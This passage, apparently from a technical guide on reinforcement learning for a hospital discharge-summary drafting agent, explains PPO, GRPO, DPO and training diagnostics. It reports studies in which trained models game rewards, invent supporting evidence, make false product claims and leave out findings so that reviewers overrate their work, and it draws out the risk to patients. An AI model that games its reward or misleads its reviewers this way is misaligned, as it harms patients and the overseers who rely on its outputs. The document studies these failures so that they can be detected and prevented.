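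Those guesses are also hard to get right. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that usually only the last token receives a reward, which makes the value model difficult to train. The problem is worse for a drafting agent that searches. If the agent never opened the radiologist's report, it omitted the nodule because of a decision it made before it started writing.

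### Separate rewards for planning, searching and writing

One answer is to reward each step separately. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes an agent with 8 billion parameters that writes research reports. It makes a rough outline, searches for material and writes each section, then repeatedly decides whether to split a section into subsections or stop.

The team first fine-tuned the agent on examples from a much larger "teacher" model. It then trained the separate skills by reinforcement learning, using about 5,150 individual actions:

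| Skill | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Planning | Two to seven subsections, a clear and logical outline, and content that is real and reliable |
| Searching | Finding the same documents as in the reference example |
| Writing | A paragraph of suitable length, good coverage and depth, claims that match their citations, and the same citations as in the reference |
| Stopping | Stopping exactly when the reference does |

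An invented citation reduces the citation score to zero. This specific penalty is far more informative than a single score at the end. A similar scheme for discharge summaries could reward the agent for opening the scan report and penalise a medication line that the discharge orders don't support.

But each of these rewards is another proxy that can be wrong. An agent that finds a better source than the teacher did loses reward. The stopping points came from making the teacher expand each report up to 12 times and picking the version that a language-model judge scored highest. Any bias the judge had toward long reports would therefore have affected when the agent learned to stop. A hospital's agent could earn the reward for opening the scan report and still leave the nodule out of its draft.

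Good individual steps don't guarantee a good report either, so the AgentCPM team added a last stage of 50 training steps in which a judge scored only the finished report, on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. This stage no longer rewarded supported claims or correct citations, so nothing in its reward would stop the agent from becoming less careful with sources.

The reports' overall score on the team's main measure, a set of 100 research tasks called DeepResearch Bench, rose from 46.7 after fine-tuning to 48.8 after the skills stage and 50.1 at the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports, which is better than reusing the training judge, but it graded them on the same four qualities that the last stage rewarded. Another benchmark grades six qualities, including how well a report supports its claims, but the agent averaged 98.5 out of 100 on it, which left little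 room to detect a change.

The reports also became more elaborate, with the number of third-level subsections per report rising from about 5 to 17, mostly during the skills stage. When the researchers forced the agent to expand its outline a fixed number of times, the judge's quality scores levelled off after about nine expansions, so at least some of the extra structure improved the scores.

None of these rewards covers revision, which is what a reviewer often wants. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, gave five research agents feedback on their reports. The agents addressed over 90% of the requests but, depending on the agent, damaged 16% to 28% of the content that had been satisfactory. One agent, DR Tulu, had been trained specifically for report writing. When the feedback pointed out one missing item, DR Tulu added it 90% of the time but made 23.5% of the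 previously covered items worse. Some of the measured damage may come from inconsistent grading by the language model that scored the reports. Even so, a physician who asks the agent to add the nodule should check that the revised draft still mentions the antibiotics.

### PatentGPT

*PatentGPT* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the patent-information company Patsnap trained three language models for patent work with PPO. Experts ranked answers to 20,000 prompts and GPT-4 ranked answers to another 80,000. The team trained one reward model on all these rankings and used it for all three language models.

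For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, and PPO used only the one with the highest reward. This concentrates training on responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. If all four were equally good and the reward model's errors followed a normal distribution, the selected response's score would be too high by about one standard deviation of those errors on average.

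The team set the KL coefficient to 0.01. If the rewards stayed on the Bradley–Terry scale, this penalty only weakly limits how far the agent can drift from the reference model, though the run may have ended far from the optimum of the penalized objective.

The team evaluated drafting on 300 writing tasks, such as turning a technical disclosure into a patent specification or adding to a set of claims. GPT-4 compared the results with those of GPT-3.5-turbo, with each pair shown in both orders, and preferred the PatentGPT models. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 rates the finished models' text above that of an older general-purpose model, but it doesn't show what the feedback loop contributed. The models had also gone through pretraining on 246 billion tokens and fine-tuning on 43,000 examples, and the evaluation didn't compare them before and after PPO. GPT-4 had also supplied four-fifths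 of the rankings used for the reward, so the agent may simply have learned to produce text that GPT-4 ranks highly.

The evaluation also doesn't show whether a patent attorney could file the drafts, whether the claims were as broad as the invention allowed, or whether the descriptions supported the claims. The largest model scored 65 on the multiple-choice section of China's patent agent examination, where 60 is a pass, but that section tests knowledge of patent law rather than drafting. People who compared answers to patent questions preferred PatentGPT's. Bai and colleagues concluded that its answers contained fewer invented statements, but a preference vote can't establish that.

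### What GRPO changes

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the value model is typically as large as the agent, so dropping it considerably reduces the memory and compute needed for training.

Instead of predicting how well a draft ought to do, GRPO has the agent write a group of $G$ drafts for the same chart and compares them with each other. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of draft $i$ is

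$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the draft gets this same advantage. Standard versions also move the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

Suppose the agent writes four summaries for the pneumonia patient. With presentation criteria marked optional, the rubric gave Draft A 0.49, Draft B 0.77, and the tidy draft that omits only the nodule 0.74. Suppose the fourth scores 0.60. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the advantages are −1.42, +1.07, +0.80 and −0.44. Training correctly pushes the agent away from Draft A, but it reinforces the draft that omits a possible cancer about three-quarters as strongly as Draft B, which is accurate.

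GRPO suits rubrics because the judge usually scores only the finished text, leaving no intermediate scores for training a value model. GRPO also compares drafts of the same chart, which adjusts for some charts being harder than others. *O-Researcher* (2026) used GRPO to train a report-writing agent on a language-model judge's criteria. The reward gave the quality score a weight of 0.6, and tool use and correct formatting 0.2 each.

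The tool-use reward shows how crude a process reward can be. It depended on how many times the agent searched or how many times it opened a page, whichever was lower. The reward rose steadily from 0 at a count of two to 1 at eight, then fell to −1 at nine, regardless of what the agent had found. Going from eight to nine would lower a report's overall reward by 0.4 before the final rescaling.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between scores. If four summaries score 0.76, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.78, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A difference of one-hundredth of a point then affects the update as much as Draft A's two material errors did, even though the reward model did worst on small gaps in the test with professional writers. A hospital could reduce the effect by skipping groups whose scores are nearly equal.

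GRPO also assigns credit less precisely, since the lisinopril line gets the same advantage as the correct diagnosis beside it. This may matter little if the value model would have been poor anyway. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* reports that GRPO can perform comparably to PPO. But much of the work behind GRPO is on mathematics, where a checker can recognise a right answer. A discharge summary cannot be checked with the same certainty.

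### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Wang and colleagues used for LLaMA-Clinic, needs neither a separate reward model nor newly written drafts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every draft of one chart, so it cancels when two drafts are compared, and the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between them. Substituting the agent's own probabilities gives a loss that ordinary supervised training can reduce:

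$$L(\theta) = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO did about as well as PPO or better in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It is much simpler to run, so it seems a sensible first choice for a hospital with a few thousand comparisons and no reinforcement learning team. But it has the same optimal policy as PPO, so a small $\beta$ amplifies a slim majority just as much. Basic DPO also learns only from stored comparisons, so it gets no feedback on the new kinds of draft the agent starts to write as it changes.

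### Signs of an unhealthy run

Engineers usually watch the average reward, which nearly always rises because training is designed to increase it. Four other metrics can show how it is rising.

| Reading | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Drafts get longer round after round | Early drafts left out necessary detail |
| Entropy (how evenly the agent spreads its probability over possible next tokens) | Falls towards zero | The agent has settled on the required format |
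| Reward spread among drafts of the same chart | Shrinks to almost nothing | All the drafts are now good |
| KL from the starting policy | Keeps climbing while reward barely improves | The agent is learning a new house style |

Length can account for a good part of an apparent improvement. Stiennon and colleagues' trained models wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the share of people who preferred these summaries to human-written ones by about five percentage points, although most people still preferred them. O-Researcher's reports also grew steadily during training, which the team took as a sign of more detail. That may be right, but the judge scored comprehensiveness but not accuracy, so padding could have produced the same growth.

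The GRPO formula can itself affect draft length. The version in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) divides each draft's contribution by its number of tokens, so training discourages each token of a bad draft less when the draft is long. If a 200-token draft and an 800-token draft both have an advantage of −1, training discourages each token of the longer one only a quarter as strongly.

Falling entropy is normal up to a point. In O-Researcher's run, entropy dropped sharply and then gradually recovered. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very small models to produce valid outputs, starting from eight different random models. In all eight runs, entropy collapsed towards zero and didn't recover, but the share of valid outputs approached 100%, so every run would have looked successful to someone watching only the reward.

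Reward spread should be read together with entropy. If both vanish, the agent is probably writing nearly the same summary every time, which leaves GRPO no score differences to learn from. If the spread vanishes while the drafts still differ, the rubric may be too easy, so it doesn't separate them. The O-Researcher team addressed part of this problem before training by having the agent answer each question eight times and discarding questions where the scores were consistently high or low.

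When KL climbs too fast, the usual remedy is to increase $\beta$. Schulman and colleagues tested a rule that adjusts $\beta$ automatically, based on the KL divergence between successive policies. It doubles $\beta$ when KL exceeds 1.5 times its target and halves $\beta$ when KL falls below the target divided by 1.5. A hospital could apply the same rule to the divergence between its current agent and its starting agent.

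A low KL can be misleading, though, because a change confined to a few words adds little to it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this argument for models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Changing the short final answer raises the KL less than changing all the reasoning before it, so training tends to change the answer. The same could happen in summaries. Suppose the agent goes from writing "all results were reviewed before discharge" in 1% of summaries to writing it in 90%, whether or not anyone reviewed them. That adds about 3.8 to the KL, or less than 0.01 per token in a 400-token draft, so the average would look almost normal. Listing the tokens whose probabilities have risen most would reveal the sentence immediately.

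## Why approval can rise while accuracy does not

Suppose the agent can write two summaries of the same hospital stay. One is accurate and lists a test result as still pending. The other replaces this with a confident but false statement. Few physicians check the summaries for accuracy, so the accurate one gets an average rating of 3.5 out of 7 and the false one gets 4.0. Before training, the agent writes the false one 20% of the time.

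The previous section derived that, under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the optimal agent multiplies the odds of one draft over another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. The wrong summary starts with a 20% share, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the half-point gap multiplies those odds by $e$, or 2.72, which raises them to 0.68 and the summary's share to 40%. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is $e^5$, or 148, and the share rises to 97%.

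| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Share of wrong summaries | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 3.60 |
| 1 | 29% | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 3.70 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3.99 |

At 0.5, the average rating rises by a tenth of a point while the share of wrong summaries doubles. A hospital that tracked only ratings would record a small improvement. The reward equals the physicians' average rating exactly, so the problem doesn't come from an error in the reward model.

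### How far an error spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general version of this calculation. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has expressed, but the result holds for any property that a draft either has or lacks, such as containing a material error. If the starting agent makes the error with probability $p$, the optimal agent's error rate differs from $p$ by

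$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{p M_1 + (1-p) M_0}.$$

$M_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting agent's drafts with the error, and $M_0$ is the same average over its drafts without the error. Training makes the error more common whenever $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$.

Shapira and colleagues point out that when the starting agent almost never makes the error, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and the effect nearly disappears. This is reassuring only if the penalty is fairly strong. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an agent that initially wrote a wrong summary 1% of the time would still end up writing it 60% of the time.

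The averages also give extra weight to the highest-scoring drafts, so a few very persuasive errors can matter more than many clumsy ones. Suppose accurate summaries always score 3.5. Nine in ten wrong summaries score 3.0 because the mistake is easy to see, and the tenth scores 4.5 because it is well written and the mistake is hidden. Wrong summaries then average 3.15, so the physicians' ratings seem to favour accuracy. With $\beta$ at 1, training reduces the share of wrong summaries from 20% to 17%. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the share is 21%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it is over 99%. A cautious pilot run could therefore make the agent more accurate, while a longer run with a weaker penalty could leave it far less accurate than before training.

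In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing with the user often received a higher reward than not agreeing, and that this difference predicted which way the model's behaviour moved.

### An experiment with human reviewers

These calculations assume that people rate some wrong drafts more highly than correct ones, and that training leads the agent to produce those wrong drafts. Wen and colleagues tested both assumptions with 150 hours of human evaluation.

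The experiments used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people had already settled the correct answers without a time limit. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, which averaged 34.

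The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on example answers and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on example programs, then trained both with PPO. They tried three rewards:

- **Task-specific.** A reward model learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.
- **General.** A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own questions.
- **Programming.** A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written only 2.4 simple tests each on average, so this was meant to imitate them.

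The programming reward's correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one reviewer and another. True correctness correlated less strongly with those verdicts, at 0.49.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage as they did so. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The reviewers judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, didn't know whether an output came from before or after PPO, and earned more for correct verdicts.

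| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

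Laziness doesn't explain the reviewers' higher error rates. The freelancers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of reviewers in each of the three comparisons, so a few gullible people didn't produce the result either.

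### How wrong answers became convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence even before PPO, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After PPO, the invented evidence seemed to support the answer. In one case the model invented economic statistics with names and dates, and the reviewer cited them as the reason for agreeing. The model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a reviewer who looked them up.

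The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, they sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made the mistake easy to notice. After training, they usually supported the same answer throughout, and any faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

Training also made the model's wrong programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers gave up on reading them and relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

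An agent that drafts discharge summaries could similarly stop making the errors physicians usually catch, such as inconsistent dates, while still making the ones they usually miss. A physician who notices a wrong date at least has a reason to check the rest of the draft carefully.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than they had under the imperfect rewards. The question-answering model's arguments for its answers were often unconvincing, so reviewers tended to say they were unsure. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than PPO itself, caused the misleading outputs.

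### What the models had to read

In their December 2025 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the question-answering models were missing most of the information they needed.

The reward model scored each answer and argument without access to the passage, so it couldn't check whether the answer was right. The agent received the passage, but the code had cut it to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to determine the answer. The starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and in their reruns PPO produced models that gave the same letter about 98% of the time. An agent in that position can hardly become more accurate, so training can mainly make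 it sound more convincing.

The programming task had a milder version of this issue. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the task's result.

They then repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but went back to the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

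The critics also saw no reward hacking in that last run, which they took as a sign that the original result was fragile. But they defined reward hacking as the reward rising while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, and the rerun can't rule that out because it involved no human reviewers. The critics also tested only one of the three rewards, with limited computing power.

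According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because people judging AI outputs also work with limited information. An appendix to the original paper does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never explains this omission and that it presents the training setup as standard practice.

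The critics seem right that this was a poor test of a well-built training loop, and the effect may be exaggerated. But the human results still show that people with the passage in front of them approved far more wrong answers after PPO, whatever caused the model to write them. The reply also partly applies to a hospital, because a physician with five minutes to review a six-day chart has limited information, and so does a reward model trained on her ratings.

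The practical lesson is to check what each model receives. Hospital charts are long, and software that cuts off the end of one without warning could put the drafting agent in the same position as the agent in this experiment.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgements of paid annotators. Physicians who rate drafts during their ordinary work resemble both groups in some ways. They have professional training and a duty to check, but are also busy users who want to finish the summary.

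### Newer experiments in which the agent had the facts

In two experiments from 2025, the agent could see the facts but the rater couldn't, which avoids the main problem with the passages. In Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *RLHS*, a shopping assistant had a table of prices and features for three products. The customer had to rely on the assistant to find out whether a product had a feature such as an 8K screen. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training.

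The researchers measured the customer's true benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest suitable one. When the simulated customer gave feedback straight after the conversation, PPO training of Llama-2-7B steadily raised satisfaction while the true benefit fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two products had 8K screens when none of the three did.

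In another version, the simulated customer gave feedback only after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement. Satisfaction and true benefit then rose together. The same contrast appeared when the team trained Llama-3-8B to recommend restaurants and to advise on online courses. Because the timing of the feedback was the main difference, this is fairly strong evidence that the harm came from the rater not knowing the outcome. A hospital could similarly ask family doctors, a few weeks later, whether the summary had turned out to be right.

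*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the trained shopping assistants claimed. The experiment varied what the assistants knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, and a language model classified the assistants' statements. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
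|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

False claims increased most where the assistant had no information. For an agent drafting a discharge summary, the closest case is probably a gap in the chart. If a blood test has no recorded result, for example, the agent could write "repeat test normal".

The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the probabilities it assigned to the answers to measure its "beliefs". By that measure, training mainly weakened the link between the facts and the model's statements to the customer, and did not make its beliefs much less accurate. If this carries over to drafting, an agent might correctly answer a direct question about the stopped lisinopril and still write the wrong medication list. However, answers to multiple-choice questions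 are only a rough indicator of what a model represents internally.

Both experiments used simulated customers for training, and good news is rewarded more directly in a sales conversation than in a discharge summary. These teams and Wen and colleagues trained only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from 2023 or 2024. A stronger agent would make fewer honest mistakes, which leaves less for training to amplify, but it might also be better at writing errors that nobody notices. None of these experiments had qualified professionals reviewing documents in their own field, so they give little basis for estimating the size of the effect in a hospital.

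### When the reviewer sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain these results with a model of a reviewer who has incomplete information. Let $s$ be everything that happened when the agent did a task, including the pages it opened and the draft it wrote, and let $G(s)$ be its true value. The reviewer sees only part of this, $O(s)$. She therefore has a belief $B$, which assigns a probability to each history $s'$ that could have produced what she sees. The value she expects is

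$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big].$$

If the reviewer compares drafts by this expected value, reward learning recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. Training then increases $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the agent's work, which measures how good the work looks. The true objective is $J$, the average of $G$.

She can be wrong in two directions. Her overestimation is $E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, her underestimation is $E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$, and a bar marks the average over everything a policy does. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

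- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar E^+$ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is $J_{\text{obs}}$. The work looks better and the reviewer overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** $\bar E^-$ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is $J$. The reviewer underestimates the work less, but the work itself is worse.

Neither definition requires any intention on the agent's part.

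Their main theorem is that a policy optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof takes only a few lines. Since $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$ for every history, averaging gives

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

Going from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ increases. This difference equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, so $\bar E^+$ must have risen or $\bar E^-$ must have fallen. A rise in $\bar E^+$ together with the rise in $J_{\text{obs}}$ is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ together with the fall in $J$ is called overjustification.

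The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees, and that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the values she expects. It also assumes that training has unlimited comparisons and reaches the optimum, and that her belief doesn't adapt as the policy changes. Lang and colleagues call their model of the reviewer optimistic because real people are less consistent, and they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

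### Hidden gaps and unnecessary proof

Suppose a physician reads an agent's summary but not the whole chart. The summary's true value is the rating she would give after reading everything. The agent has failed to open the radiologist's report, and it can either warn her that it did not or leave out the scan entirely. If it leaves out the scan, she is 90% sure that the agent read the report and found nothing to follow up, which would make the summary worth 6. If she is wrong, it is worth 2. The summary therefore looks to her to be worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6.

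Now suppose the agent opens everything and checks every drug against the discharge orders. It can write a short medication list or also include the date and wording of the order beside each drug. If the physician sees only the short list, they think there is a 50% chance the agent checked it, so the summary looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.

| Situation | What the agent writes | True value | How it looks to her |
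|---|---|---|---|
| Scan report won't open | A warning that someone must check the scan | 4 | 4 |
| Scan report won't open | Nothing about the scan | 2 | 5.6 |
| Medication list checked | A short list | 6 | 4 |
| Medication list checked | A long list with the order for each drug | 5 | 5 |

In the first situation, training leads to deceptive inflation. The physician overestimates the silent summary by 3.6 points, so it appears more valuable than the warning. Training therefore favours it, and the patient's nodule goes unmentioned. In the second, training leads to overjustification. It favours the long list, so the physician no longer underestimates the agent's work, but the family doctor gets a document that is harder to use.

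The physician's trust in the agent determines which failure occurs. She prefers a draft that says nothing about the scan if she is more than 50% sure that no warning means no problem, and she prefers the long list if she is less than 75% sure that the agent checked the drugs. If her trust were the same in both cases, a level of 60% would encourage both failures, and every level would encourage at least one. More sceptical reviewers would get more warnings, but also more padding.

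Lang and colleagues tested a similar pair of cases with simple simulated agents that install software. One could hide error messages from the log the reviewer reads, and the other could print long logs to prove that an installation had worked. The first agent switched behaviour at exactly the level of trust the theory predicted, and the second did so with four exceptions.

The theorem excludes randomness in what the reviewer sees, but a physician may open different parts of the chart on different days. This could help, because an agent can't rely on a gap staying hidden if she sometimes looks. The theorem also doesn't predict how often training will go wrong or by how much. If what the physician sees is enough to tell better summaries from worse ones, the policy that looks best to her is also the best one, and neither failure has to occur.

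Knowing what the reviewer believes would help to some extent. When Lang and colleagues built the reviewer's exact beliefs into reward learning, the simulated agents chose the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the reviewer's choices were compatible with more than one set of values, so even unlimited feedback couldn't show which was right. A hospital would find this harder, because it would need to know how likely each physician thinks it is that a summary with no warning leaves out a problem.

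## Recognising and limiting reward gaming

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in it rather than by writing better documents. Any flaw is enough, such as a judge that gives credit too easily or a rubric that leaves something out, and the agent doesn't have to mislead a person. Lee's patent model gamed its reward by putting 173 limiting words into one claim, which anyone reading the claim could see. Most gaming is harder to notice, because the drafts look normal and the reward also rises in a successful run. To distinguish gaming from real improvement, someone has to score the drafts in a way that training doesn't use.

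### Early signs in summarisation

OpenAI researchers encountered reward gaming in some of their first attempts to train language models on human preferences. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models on 60,000 comparisons of summaries. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers rated these summaries very highly, and the team suspected that the labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb. That seems plausible, because a copied sentence is much easier to check than a paraphrase.

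Copying keeps a summary close to its source, so the labellers had some reason to like it. Copying is riskier in a discharge summary, because later documents in the chart replace earlier ones. If the agent copies the admission medication list, the lisinopril line is wrong even though it matches the chart word for word.

Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when summarisers are optimised more strongly against a reward model. They trained several summarisers with different KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people eventually liked them less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

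### How far to push a reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained agents against those smaller models. At any point, they could use the large model to check an agent's true score.

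For reinforcement learning, the gain in true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient $a$ describes how fast the score improves at first, and $b$ how strongly gaming eats into the improvement. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\log d$, which is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The whole gain has disappeared at $d = e^{a/b}$.

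With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the curve gives these values:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence $d^2$ | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

An agent loses less by stopping too early than by stopping too late. One that stops at half the distance to the peak keeps 85% of the best possible gain, while one that goes to twice the distance to the peak keeps only 61%. The reward that the agent trains on keeps rising throughout, so that reward doesn't show the peak or the decline.

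Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline in true score less severe. A KL penalty did not raise the true score an agent reached at a given distance from its starting model. It acted much like stopping early, so a hospital still has to find where the true score peaks. The coefficients depend on the reward model and the data, and estimating them requires trustworthy scores from several points in a run.

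### Judges that give credit too easily

The same pattern appears with rubrics. After the comparison of judges described earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the answers, but its scores did not affect training.

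To measure gaming, the researchers looked at what the agent had just learned to get credit for. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test questions in each field. For question $i$ and criterion $k$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. With weights $w_{i,k}$, the exploitation rate is

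$$\text{Exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

Suppose the hospital's judge newly credits a summary on four criteria: medication list (weight 1.0), follow-up of scan findings (1.0), headings (0.3) and closing advice (0.3). The panel agrees except on the scan, which the summary never mentions. The exploitation rate is then 1.0/2.6, or 38%.

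Under the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger agents, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points under the weak judge in medicine.

A rising rate alone doesn't show that an agent is gaming more. A careless judge gives some undeserved credit at every checkpoint, and that credit makes up a larger share of new credit once real improvement slows. Other measurements do point to gaming here. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the agent trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The agent trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%.

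Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The examples below show how each might look in a discharge summary.

| Judge's error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the nodule and the date of the next scan, and the draft gives only the nodule |
| Treats something implied as if the draft stated it | 34.6% | The draft reports worse kidney function, and the judge assumes it also says to stop lisinopril |
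| Accepts something on the same topic | 29.4% | The draft says "see your doctor about your lungs" instead of recommending a scan in three months |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A hospital could therefore plant each error in a few drafts and measure how often they mislead its judge. Language models classified the errors, so the exact proportions are less certain than they look.

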